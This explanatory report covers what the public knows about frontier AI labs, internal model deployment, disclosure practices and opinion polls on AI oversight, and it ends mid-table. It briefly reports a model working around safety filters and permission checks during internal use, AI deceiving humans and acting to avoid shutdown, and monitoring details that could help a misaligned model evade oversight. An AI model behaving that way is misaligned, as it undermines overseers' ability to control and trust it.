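# What the public knows about frontier AI development, and the case for transparency and a public say in private AI labs

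## What frontier AI labs build and what outsiders can see

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) are the best-known examples. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Outsiders rely heavily on the companies to learn how they build a model, what they find when they test it, and what their staff do with it before anyone else can try it.

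A released model is one that customers or the public can use. An internal model is one that the company's staff use but the company has not released. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that made it, for example to write code or run research, whether or not customers have it too. Some writers reserve the term for systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects that narrower usage because it leaves out a model that customers can buy but that the lab also uses to generate training data for its successor or maintain the lab's infrastructure.

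The models on sale at the end of 2026 are already very capable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) reports that the company's new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check.

The labs hold stronger models than these. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones to the news site Axios, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how an unreleased research version of Claude made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function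 closely tied to the prime numbers. The company did not expect the same techniques to settle the hypothesis. Mills reports that by late November, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Outsiders can study such results but cannot question the model that produced them.

### From training to release

Anthropic's documents let readers follow a model from training to release. Other labs may take different steps or take them in a different order.

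Training has two phases. In pretraining the model learns from a very large body of data, and in post-training the developer shapes it into an assistant that behaves as the company wants. Outsiders normally learn little about this process during training and not much more afterwards. Their information comes mostly from the system card, which a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is about 210 pages long but describes the training data in only a few sentences, as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and material that other models generated. *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI on the models Anthropic released in June 2026, lists the number of parameters, the architecture, and the training data and methods as undisclosed.

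Anthropic starts testing a model before training ends. It evaluates "snapshots" from different points in training, and also a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which gives a better idea of what the model could do for someone who got past them. The company ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself and brought in external evaluators for some. The public learns the results when the system card comes out, though news occasionally arrives sooner. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing a model called Astra and could not rule out that the model had critical cyberattack capabilities. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company told Axios first that it was slowing the release.

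A company decides what to do with test results partly by following its safety framework, a published set of rules for testing models for severe risks and acting on the findings. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and commits the company to test for them and publish its findings. Because the framework is public before the model exists, outsiders can compare the company's conduct with its rules, though they cannot always use the rules to predict what the company will do, as the case of Claude Mythos Preview showed in spring 2026.

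Early signs in training suggested that this model would be unusually strong. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a new model widely, to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. Staff began using it on February 24 and found that it could discover and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore gave it only to a small number of partners for defensive work. It published a system card on April 7, six weeks after internal use began. In a footnote to the card, the company explains that it withheld the model from general sale on its own judgment, not because its framework required it.

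Frontier AI labs normally use their models internally before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, predicted that companies would put their most advanced systems to work internally first. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) confirms that the company deploys its frontier models internally before releasing them. A system card can later disclose some of what happened during this period. The card for Mythos 5.1, for instance, reports that during internal use the model worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored.

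Cards don't cover models that are never released. Anthropic's risk reports partly fill this gap. The company expects to publish one every three to six months, and each covers all its models, including those it runs only internally. The public learned of "Model 2" from the August 2026 report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the model appeared to be stronger than the best available one, staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains but does not intend to sell.

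Companies sometimes give some users more access to a model than others. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with two levels of safeguards: anyone can use Fable, while organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research must apply for Mythos. In September, OpenAI announced a broad release of Astra but at first limited its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Once a model is released, outsiders can run their own tests and publish the faults they find. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) treats this scrutiny as a form of accountability, since companies often fix problems once they become visible, and finds no equivalent for internal use. It contrasts this with medicine, where a drug company must give the regulator its trial plans and results before it can sell a drug.

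Even full disclosure would not tell outsiders everything about what AI models can do, because the companies themselves are unsure. Mythos Preview got top marks on many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company had to rely on noisy trends and staff impressions, which it calls "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". Anthropic had the same difficulty with Model 2, and said it was less confident in this assessment than in those in earlier reports.

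### Why companies hold things back

Trade secrets are the most obvious reason. Charnock and colleagues note that how a lab divides its computing power between staff and customers would reveal its research strategy, and that details of a model's lineage could alert rivals to a new training run long before release. Publishing such figures might also speed up competition, because a lab that sees a rival shift computing power toward internal research could feel pressure to do the same.

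Labs also withhold details for security and to prevent misuse. A detailed description of a monitoring system helps attackers evade it, and might also help a misaligned model (one with goals its developers did not intend) evade it. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it redacted passages because they could make misuse easier, or because they were commercially sensitive and publishing them would have too little public benefit.

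There is less evidence about legal liability. The design firm ZURB cites a lawyer who told the news site TechCrunch that a company that breaks a very specific safety promise may face a claim of deceptive marketing. If lawyers inside the labs give the same advice, labs would have a reason to prefer vague commitments to precise ones. Concern for reputation also favors vagueness, since a lab that admits to letting models run for hours with little human review invites awkward questions.

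A company may also prefer to withhold the model itself, as well as information about it. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) lists the work a release requires: filters against dangerous requests, user interfaces, arrangements with cloud providers, legal and press work, and extra training in skills the lab's own researchers do not need, such as slide design. He adds that companies may fear a public or government backlash against each more powerful release. He infers from these incentives that the gap between internal and released models will widen. He proposes barring labs from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days.

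Trade secrets and the risk of misuse are reasons not to publish something, but they are much weaker reasons to hide it from a regulator or an inspector who is bound by confidentiality. A company concerned about its reputation, however, may worry specifically about what the regulator will think. Charnock and colleagues concede that no form of restricted disclosure removes that worry, though they think a lab is better off finding its bad practices early.

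### Who gets told

Disclosure can go to three audiences. The public gets system cards, risk reports and whatever the press finds out. Governments can also receive confidential filings, such as the summaries of risks from internal use that California's SB 53 requires developers to send to the state. Appointed inspectors, or outside evaluators, are independent people or organizations that test a company's models or check its safety claims, and they may see material that nobody else outside the company does. Charnock and colleagues would give the public high-level summaries and reserve the sensitive detail for regulators and trusted third parties.

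A company can disclose enough to satisfy one of these audiences but not another. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its *2025 pilot risk report*. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, received all the removed text, and Anthropic asked it to comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. METR could therefore judge the whole argument, while ordinary readers had to rely on METR's opinion of the passages they couldn't see.

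That opinion can be informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February risk report, finds no problem with how the company presented its evidence, but recommends that it survey more of its staff about their use of the models and give them finer-grained answers to choose from. Without an inspector, readers have to trust that a report is complete. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praised the company's August report for revealing a good deal that it did not have to disclose, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

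### From being asked to deciding

Public voice means any way in which people outside a company influence its decisions, rather than just learn about them. It varies in strength. The weakest form is consultation, in which the company asks for people's views but remains free to ignore them. Requiring their consent is stronger, because the company cannot go ahead unless they agree. The strongest form is the power to decide, in which outsiders choose the course themselves and may pick one that the company never proposed.

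Anthropic alone decided, for example, that its staff would use Mythos Preview and that a few partners would get it. If it had consulted the public, it might have asked a randomly chosen panel to comment on that plan. Under a consent rule, it would have needed the panel's agreement before February 24. A panel with the power to decide could have ordered a general release or forbidden even internal use.

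So far, labs have mostly supported disclosure measures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains that the company backed transparency laws in 2025 so that the public and scientists could see risks emerge, and so that legislators could later use the evidence to write well-aimed rules. He now thinks transparency is not enough. He proposes compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block any model that poses unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up the other three. This would be a consent requirement, but the government would decide, and citizens would have a say only through the officials they elect. The law's definition of "deployment" would also matter. *AI Behind Closed Doors* points out that the word can often be read to include internal use, and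 that some definitions expressly include it.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Evidence on all this comes from several places, and a source that is good for one question may be useless for another.

| Evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | What do people know about the labs, and what do they want from them? | Whether their beliefs are accurate, and whether their wishes would survive a full briefing |
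| Scorecards | How much does each company publish compared with its rivals? | Whether the published material is true and complete |
| Laws | What must a company disclose, and to whom? | Whether it complies, unless someone checks |
| Inspections | Do the company's claims stand up to evidence from inside? | Anything outside the access that the inspector had |
| Incidents and leaks | What has gone wrong that outsiders would otherwise have missed? | How often such things happen, since an unknown number never come to light |

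Deciding whether the public *ought* to have a say requires philosophical argument. A survey might find that most people want a vote on what a lab builds, and an inspection might find that the lab takes risks with other people's safety, but neither finding would settle whether those people have a right to direct a private company or would direct it well. A philosophical argument can address both questions, but its premises about what the labs are doing have to come from the other kinds of evidence.

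## What surveys show people know about AI and the companies building it

To find out what people know about AI, pollsters ask how much they have heard about it, whether they recognize the companies, whether they understand how a chatbot (a program such as ChatGPT that answers typed questions) produces its replies, and whether they can tell what AI can already do. The results differ so much that "public awareness of AI" means little unless we know which question the pollsters asked. Most of these surveys were done in the United States, and nearly all concern products that people can already use.

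### Hearing about AI

Almost every American adult has heard of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults between February 17 and 23, 2026, and found that 48% had heard or read "a lot" about AI and another 48% "a little". The share who had heard a lot rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, or about seven points a year. Growth may have stalled since, but Pew dropped a short preamble from the question in 2026, so the 2025 and 2026 figures are not strictly comparable. Awareness of chatbots has kept growing, with the share of adults who had heard a lot about them rising from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026.

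People who have heard a lot about AI may have heard about different things. When Pew asked people which technology first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots, either in general or by brand. Robots or science fiction, including films like "The Terminator", were mentioned by 8%, images and videos by 7%, and generative AI or large language models by 6%.

People's answers to this kind of question also change within a few months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two waves of a survey of about 1,300 US adults, most of whom took part in both. In February and March, 45% had heard "a great deal" or "a lot" about AI, close to Pew's figure, and in June and July 43% had. Individual answers changed much more than these totals. Among the 1,240 people who answered both times, the correlation between their first and second answers was only 0.56, where 1 would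 mean that everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else. Since the totals hardly changed, many people must have moved in opposite directions. This suggests that people choose rather loosely between "a lot" and "a moderate amount", though some may really have heard more about AI between the two waves.

Asking people to rate their own knowledge raises a similar difficulty, since they can rate it too low as well as too high. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 12% of Americans felt they knew a great deal about AI and 35% a good amount. Public First, a research firm, found that about a third were confident they could explain how modern AI models worked, when only about 13% regularly used a chatbot. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) cites a 2020 survey of Australians, conducted before ChatGPT existed, in which most participants understood the technology well enough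 even if they thought they lacked knowledge.

### Recognizing the companies

Far fewer people know the names of the AI labs than have heard of AI. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, report on a survey that their team at the California Institute of Technology ran with the polling company YouGov from March 13 to 20, 2026. They showed 2,187 registered voters a list of companies and asked which ones they had heard of. At least 92% recognized each of the five big technology companies (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta). For the others the figures were much lower:

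| Company | Registered voters who had heard of it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Nvidia, which makes AI chips | 54% |
| Anthropic | 47% |
| DeepSeek, a Chinese lab | 42% |
| xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | 15% |
| Moros, which does not exist | 1.8% |

The result for Moros is reassuring because it means very few people ticked names they didn't know. In that respect, the survey is better than surveys in which people only report how much they have heard.

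Still, recognizing a name takes very little knowledge. The 96% who had heard of Google may know it only for its search engine and not know that it also trains frontier models. The figure for xAI may understate awareness, since people can know of Musk's chatbot, Grok, without knowing the company's name. News coverage that spring of Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense probably raised its figure.

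Recognition is also uneven. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, and people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely than those who had not gone beyond high school. Men were about 12 points more likely than women to have heard of it. If Anthropic asked for volunteers to comment on its plans, it would probably hear from an unusually educated and Democratic group.

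A second survey, from almost the same weeks, suggests that even people who recognize the names often know little more. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 US adults open-ended questions and recorded their spoken answers. One question listed six companies, most with their main AI product, so people did not have to remember these themselves. It asked whether they had strong feelings about any of the companies, and most had little to say. Slingshot's explanation is that they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart, but because the question was about feelings, some may have known the difference and not cared.

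Slingshot also described an incident in which Grok generated and posted sexualized pictures of real people. At least 1.8 million of the pictures showed women, often without their consent, and over 23,000 showed children. In their replies, 13% of respondents said they had not heard of the incident. The true share may be higher, because respondents were speaking freely and did not have to mention whether they had heard of it.

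Many Americans are also mistaken or unsure about which country leads in frontier AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States, 18% said the two were about equal and 33% were not sure. The most capable public models come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are all American companies. But Pew asked about AI in general, so some people may have been thinking of robots or factories. Chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to pick China (36% of each group), though users were more likely to give an answer and somewhat more likely to name the United States.

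### How a chatbot produces an answer

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI and released the full data. Their analysis focused on attitudes. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), by the education researcher Punya Mishra, uses the same data to examine how well people understood the technology.

Most respondents (86%) correctly answered that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but only 28% correctly answered that a chatbot responds to a question by guessing which words should come next from patterns it has learned. The largest share, 45%, thought it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each reply.

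The public as a whole did barely better than the 25% correct that blind guessing among four answers would produce. But people were not guessing blindly, because that would have split the wrong answers about evenly, and the database answer was seven times as popular as the hidden human. Many people evidently think of a chatbot as a kind of search engine.

Respondents did somewhat better on two other questions. Asked how AI learns to write, 39% correctly answered that it reads huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers wrote rules for it and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. 51% knew the meaning of "hallucination", the usual term for a model making things up. Some took the word literally and thought the AI was creating images in its mind.

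Some of the wrong answers are partly true, so the public looks a little more ignorant than it is. Many chatbots can now search the web before they reply, so someone who has seen one do this has a reason to say that it looks things up, even though the model still composes the text word by word. People also play a large part in training. Loakman and Lin note that post-training typically requires a lot of data on human preferences. A respondent who chose the answer about people typing in replies was wrong about where most of a model's knowledge comes from, but had some idea of how developers shape its behavior.

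Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will trust it too much, because they assume it is retrieving verified facts. This is plausible, though the survey did not test whether those people trusted chatbots more.

Using AI more does not seem to correct the mistake. Among regular users, 27% gave the right answer about how replies are made and 44% chose the database, almost the same as everyone else. Users and non-users were about equally likely to know what hallucination meant (49% and 52%), though regular users did better on how AI learns. Meanwhile, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% of Americans had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. If Mishra's results still hold, many of these new users will learn little about how chatbots work from using them.

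### What AI can already do

The most ambitious test of public knowledge is a survey published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The research firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5 and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents read a list of 16 abilities and said whether AI already had each one, would have it within 2–3 years, in 4–9 years, or in 10 or more years, or would never have it. They could also answer that they were not sure.

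Many people knew that AI could already recommend films and products and translate correctly. Many also knew that it could not experience genuine emotions or run a successful company. Fewer people, just under half, knew that AI could deceive humans, and fewer still knew that it could act to avoid being shut down. People see recommendations and translations every day, but they are unlikely to see a model resist a shutdown and would have to hear about it from researchers or the labs.

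Bryson Gillette then sorted people by how many answers they got right, and rated 24% high, 61% moderate and 15% low. How much these people know depends on how the firm scored the answers. The firm marks the abilities that AI already had, and for those the only correct answer is "already can". It does not explain which answers it accepted for the other abilities. It probably accepted any answer that placed the ability in the future or ruled it out. If so, the six options reduce to two, can and cannot, and we can calculate how well someone would score by tossing a coin.

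Someone who answers by flipping a coin averages 8 correct answers out of 16. The probability of getting exactly *k* right is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 16, divided by 2¹⁶ (65,536). The last column below shows the sum of these probabilities within each band.

| Band | Correct answers | Survey respondents | Coin-flippers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12–16 | 24% | 4% |
| Moderate | 8–11 | 61% | 56% |
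| Low | 0–7 | 15% | 40% |

The public clearly did better than random guessing would, with six times as many high scorers and far fewer low ones. But a person who knew nothing and guessed between "can" and "cannot" would most likely get a "moderate" score, so the 61% does not show how many Americans have a fair grasp of what AI can do.

People with sweeping beliefs about AI can also get a respectable score. Someone who thinks AI can already do everything on the list gets all the "can" items right, and someone who thinks it can do none of it gets the rest right. Their scores add up to 16, so at least one of them must score 8 or more and count as moderately knowledgeable or better.

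A respondent who picked among the six options at random would score lower than one who flipped a coin between "can" and "cannot," because only one of the six options is correct for an ability that AI already has. If the list contained eight such abilities and eight others, and "not sure" always counted as wrong, the random picker would average about 6.7 correct answers out of 16, compared with 8 for the coin-flipper. The coin flip is therefore a fair benchmark for people who guess between "can" and "cannot," but too high a benchmark for people who answer without reading the questions.

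These weaknesses matter less for the test's intended purpose. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the survey measured people's understanding so that results could be compared across groups. A rough ranking is good enough for that, and the groups differ in believable ways. More than half of the high scorers had been to college, while 78% of the low scorers had not.

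People's test scores only loosely matched how they rated their own knowledge. Younger adults were more likely to claim working or advanced knowledge of AI, and over half of those 55 or older claimed only a basic understanding. Yet 47% of the high scorers were 55 or older. High and moderate scorers used AI about as much as adults in general, which fits Mishra's finding that regular users understood chatbots no better than other people.

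Any answer key for AI also goes out of date. The answer most likely to do so here is the one on running a successful company, which counted as beyond AI in autumn 2025. Models have since become able to work alone for much longer, as with the 30-hour rewriting of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They are still a long way from managing a business, but a pollster who repeated the test would have to check the old key before using it again. The scoring also discards some of what people knew. Under the natural reading, someone who expected AI to run companies within three years got the same credit as someone who thought it never would, though one of them will turn out to have understood the technology much better.

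### Other countries and experts

Researchers have gathered less evidence outside the United States. The broadest comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. The survey was mainly about regulation but included three factual questions, each with four possible answers and an "I don't know" option.

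The first question asked people to pick out an AI application, and the answer was face recognition for unlocking a smartphone. The second asked for a company known for developing AI and offered Anthropic alongside Maersk (a shipping line), Rio Tinto (a mining group) and Allianz (an insurer). The third asked for a feared consequence of AI. The answer was the mass production of convincing fake videos, and the alternatives included falling handwriting skills and a reversal of the Earth's magnetic poles.

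About 3,274 people, or 23%, answered all three questions correctly. That is far more than the 1.6% expected from blind guessing, but low for questions with such implausible wrong answers. Anthropic is the most likely source of mistakes, since more than half of American voters did not recognize its name a few months later. The other 77% may still have known something, because Lundgren and Tallberg put anyone who made even one mistake in the low-knowledge group.

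Some people may have failed the quiz through carelessness. Earlier in the survey, a long question told respondents to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". About 39% did not do so, ranging from 28.5% in South Africa to 52.6% in India. Lundgren and Tallberg call this check demanding, and failing it doesn't prove that someone rushed through the whole survey. But a short quiz is a weak basis for comparing what people in different countries know when failures to follow instructions are this common and vary this much between countries.

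Comparisons between experts and the public mostly cover opinions, so they cannot measure a gap in knowledge. In 2025, Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI and 212 members of the public. They recruited through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, and most respondents were European, so neither group is a representative sample. Among the public respondents, 74% were firmly convinced that AI cannot be creative, compared with 32% of the practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may be more willing to call a new combination of existing ideas creative. If so, the two groups could agree on what the models do but disagree on what "creative" means.

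In 2024, Pew surveyed more than 5,000 members of the American public and more than 1,000 people who had published on AI. The experts were much more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on medical care, the economy and education. They may be better informed, but they also work in the field and may gain from its growth. Technical expertise doesn't bring inside information, either. A university researcher who could explain in detail how a language model is trained may know no more than anyone else about the unreleased models at OpenAI or Anthropic.

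### What people know about the labs' plans

Some labs have said openly that their largest ambition is to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Pollsters have a hard time measuring awareness of this goal without naming it, and once they name it, some people will say they already knew.

The Future of Life Institute told survey respondents that companies including Meta and OpenAI had said they intended to build "Superhuman AI", then asked for the respondents' views. About half expected it within five years, but the survey did not measure how many already knew of the companies' intentions.

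Morning Consult came closer to testing prior knowledge in *AI Users Support a Pause As Singularity Fears Ramp Up* (2023). It asked Americans how much they had seen, read or heard about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a machine's ability to do any task a human can, and about the "AI singularity", the point at which such a system exceeds human intelligence. Three in five had come across at least something about artificial general intelligence, and two in five were aware of the singularity. But people who have heard of an idea may not know that a particular company is trying to make it real.

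No published survey appears to have asked whether people know that labs use models internally before releasing them and never release some models, or what people know about automated AI research, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems. The Future of Life Institute's survey touched on automated AI research, but it gave respondents information instead of testing what they knew. Respondents read that superhuman AI would be able to design better AI systems, and that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks. Even so, few thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

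Public knowledge may have changed since these surveys. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and posted that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The post went viral and brought the issue to a much wider audience. Without surveys from before and after the post, we can't tell how many people absorbed its message.

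The existing quizzes cannot fill this gap because they test understanding of the technology, which is separate from knowing what a company intends to do with it. A person could explain next-word prediction perfectly without knowing that Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company published anything about it. Another might believe that chatbots look up their answers in a database but know from the news that labs hold back their strongest models. The second person would fail Searchlight's question but would have more of the knowledge needed to judge whether a lab should tell the public about its internal models.

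A pollster could test this directly by listing things AI companies might do, such as using unreleased models to write their own software, and asking which of them really happen. The list would need some false statements, for the same reason that the Caltech team invented Moros. The pollster would also have to allow for facts the companies had not yet disclosed. Before August 2026, for example, hardly anyone outside Anthropic could have correctly answered a question about Model 2.

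## What polls show people want, and how much wording matters

Americans may know little about the AI labs, but most tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, that the government should do more to regulate it, and that they don't trust the companies to make the decisions. The details of their answers depend a good deal on how the question is worded, and several pollsters have a stake in the results.

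### Who people trust to decide

The largest survey comes from Anthropic, one of the labs. For its Anthropic Public Record series, YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use, the lowest figure for any institution listed. State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%. Anthropic gains from appearing to listen, since it sells AI and promotes its own regulatory proposals in the same article, but this result is more credible because it reflects badly on Anthropic's own industry.

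Bryson Gillette polled adults for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, on who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organizations came first and national regulatory agencies a close second, followed by independent scientific organizations and then the companies. The institute says about half of adults favored one of the two kinds of scientific organization. Government did better here than in Anthropic's survey, perhaps because people can want a government agency to decide even if they don't much trust the government.

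Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, report on a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. On a scale up to 10, 78% of respondents rated the importance of having a responsible body oversee the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48% rated it 10. When asked who they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Most of those who chose an institution picked a multinational or public-private partnership.

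Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. Since the list had no "don't know" option, that answer could equally mean that respondents distrusted everyone on the list. Operating a model is also a different job from overseeing the company that operates it. The list did not include the public itself, whether through a vote or a citizens' panel.

In December 2025 Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, and 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry's share is surprisingly high next to the 15% in Anthropic's survey. But these four answers cover 89% of voters, so the poll probably didn't offer independent experts, the clear favorites in Anthropic's survey.

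Poll results on state versus federal regulation conflict even more. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulation, 15% preferred the states and 33% were not sure. Yet Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that voters trust the states over the federal government by more than three to one. Public Citizen is an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, and the memo argues that states should be allowed to pass their own AI laws. Both results could be right, because someone may think AI needs national rules and still expect Congress to write bad ones.

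Party loyalty also affects the answers. Pew Research Center, which has no stake in AI policy, found in February 2026 that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. Since 2024, the share who doubted the government had fallen from 70% to 61% among Republicans and risen from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Many people were probably judging whoever was in office, since the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in that time.

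### Oversight and speed

Support for more regulation is broad. In Annenberg's spring wave, 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the summer 68% did, a rise small enough to be chance. In both waves, only 8% said it had done too much. The summer majority included 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans.

Support for government involvement shrinks when the questions become specific. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. When Anthropic asked about eight areas separately, majorities wanted more than a minimal government role only in privacy and child safety.

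The two best recent polls nearly agree on the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Pew's figures from February were 63% and 2%, with 16% choosing "not sure". In a May poll by YouGov (2026), 71% chose "too fast", but a similar question about three weeks later produced a lower figure.

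People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting someone to slow it down. When Anthropic asked people to choose the three best ways to make AI serve humanity, 27% chose slowing development for safety, while 47% chose holding companies legally liable for harm and 44% chose putting safety before growth. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about half wanted it to give high priority to promoting innovation. Some people must therefore want more innovation from a technology they think is already moving too fast.

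The Future of Life Institute's poll found stronger demands, with 73% supporting "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. Respondents rated each approach separately, so they could support both without saying which they preferred.

### Disclosure

Pollsters mostly ask about regulation in general, which could mean anything from a warning label to a ban. They rarely ask whether companies should have to tell the public what they know.

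The most direct evidence is Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Verasight, a survey company, paid for the poll itself and questioned 1,690 adults in June 2026. It found that 89% supported making AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, including 55% who strongly supported it. In answer to another question, 89% also supported independent review before deployment.

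These figures are probably too high. Respondents had to choose among two degrees of support and two of opposition, with no neutral option, and the question included no argument against disclosure. A requirement to publish test results seems to have no drawbacks until someone mentions trade secrets or the risk of helping attackers.

The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill to protect AI company employees who report safety risks or legal violations to the government. The question, published in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), was a harder test of support because it included opponents' argument that employees might leak company secrets under the guise of safety. Support was 69%, with 14% opposed and 17% not sure. Support rises to 83% if we leave out those who were not sure, so the difference in answer choices may explain much of the gap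 from Verasight's 89%.

Other evidence is less direct. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 adults to pick five principles to guide AI research, and transparency, safety and accountability were among the favorites. But people can choose a principle without giving anything up, and we can't infer from that choice what they think a company should publish. GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reports that three-quarters of Massachusetts voters favored regulations that would create a commission to help regulate AI companies. The commission would consider whether to hire outside auditors, but we can't tell from support for the whole package how many people wanted the audits.

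None of these pollsters reports asking whether labs should have to disclose serious incidents, or what they should reveal about models used only by their own staff. Verasight's question about "their most powerful AI systems" could cover internal models, but respondents who had never heard of such models probably thought of products like ChatGPT.

### How much the wording matters

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll is useful for testing how wording affects answers because it asked about similar policies in several ways. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters through panels that people choose to join. The institute describes its research as independent, but its report reads as a case for mandatory safety standards.

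The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. The highest figure came from a choice between mandatory standards and no regulation, which would leave all responsibility for illegal activity with users. The lowest came from a question about government testing for national security risks, which included critics' warning that testing might slow American AI development. The institute attributes this range to framing, but the policies also differed, and a person could consistently support mandatory standards and oppose government testing.

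The poll's questions about bans are a cleaner test, because the ban stayed nearly the same while the alternative changed. Support for a local ban on data centers was 57% when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative included safety rules and help for displaced workers. Support for a temporary ban on building more powerful AI fell even further, from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when it was mandatory standards. Two-thirds of that ban's apparent supporters wanted something milder, which the first question hadn't offered. Campaigners on either side could therefore quote an accurate figure that supports their position.

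RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which support for a new local data center fell as the expected rise in energy bills grew. In an older survey on pausing AI research, Rethink Priorities found less support than YouGov had, and suggested that its own more neutral wording might be the reason.

| Reported by | Proposal | One version | Another version |
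|---|---|---|---|
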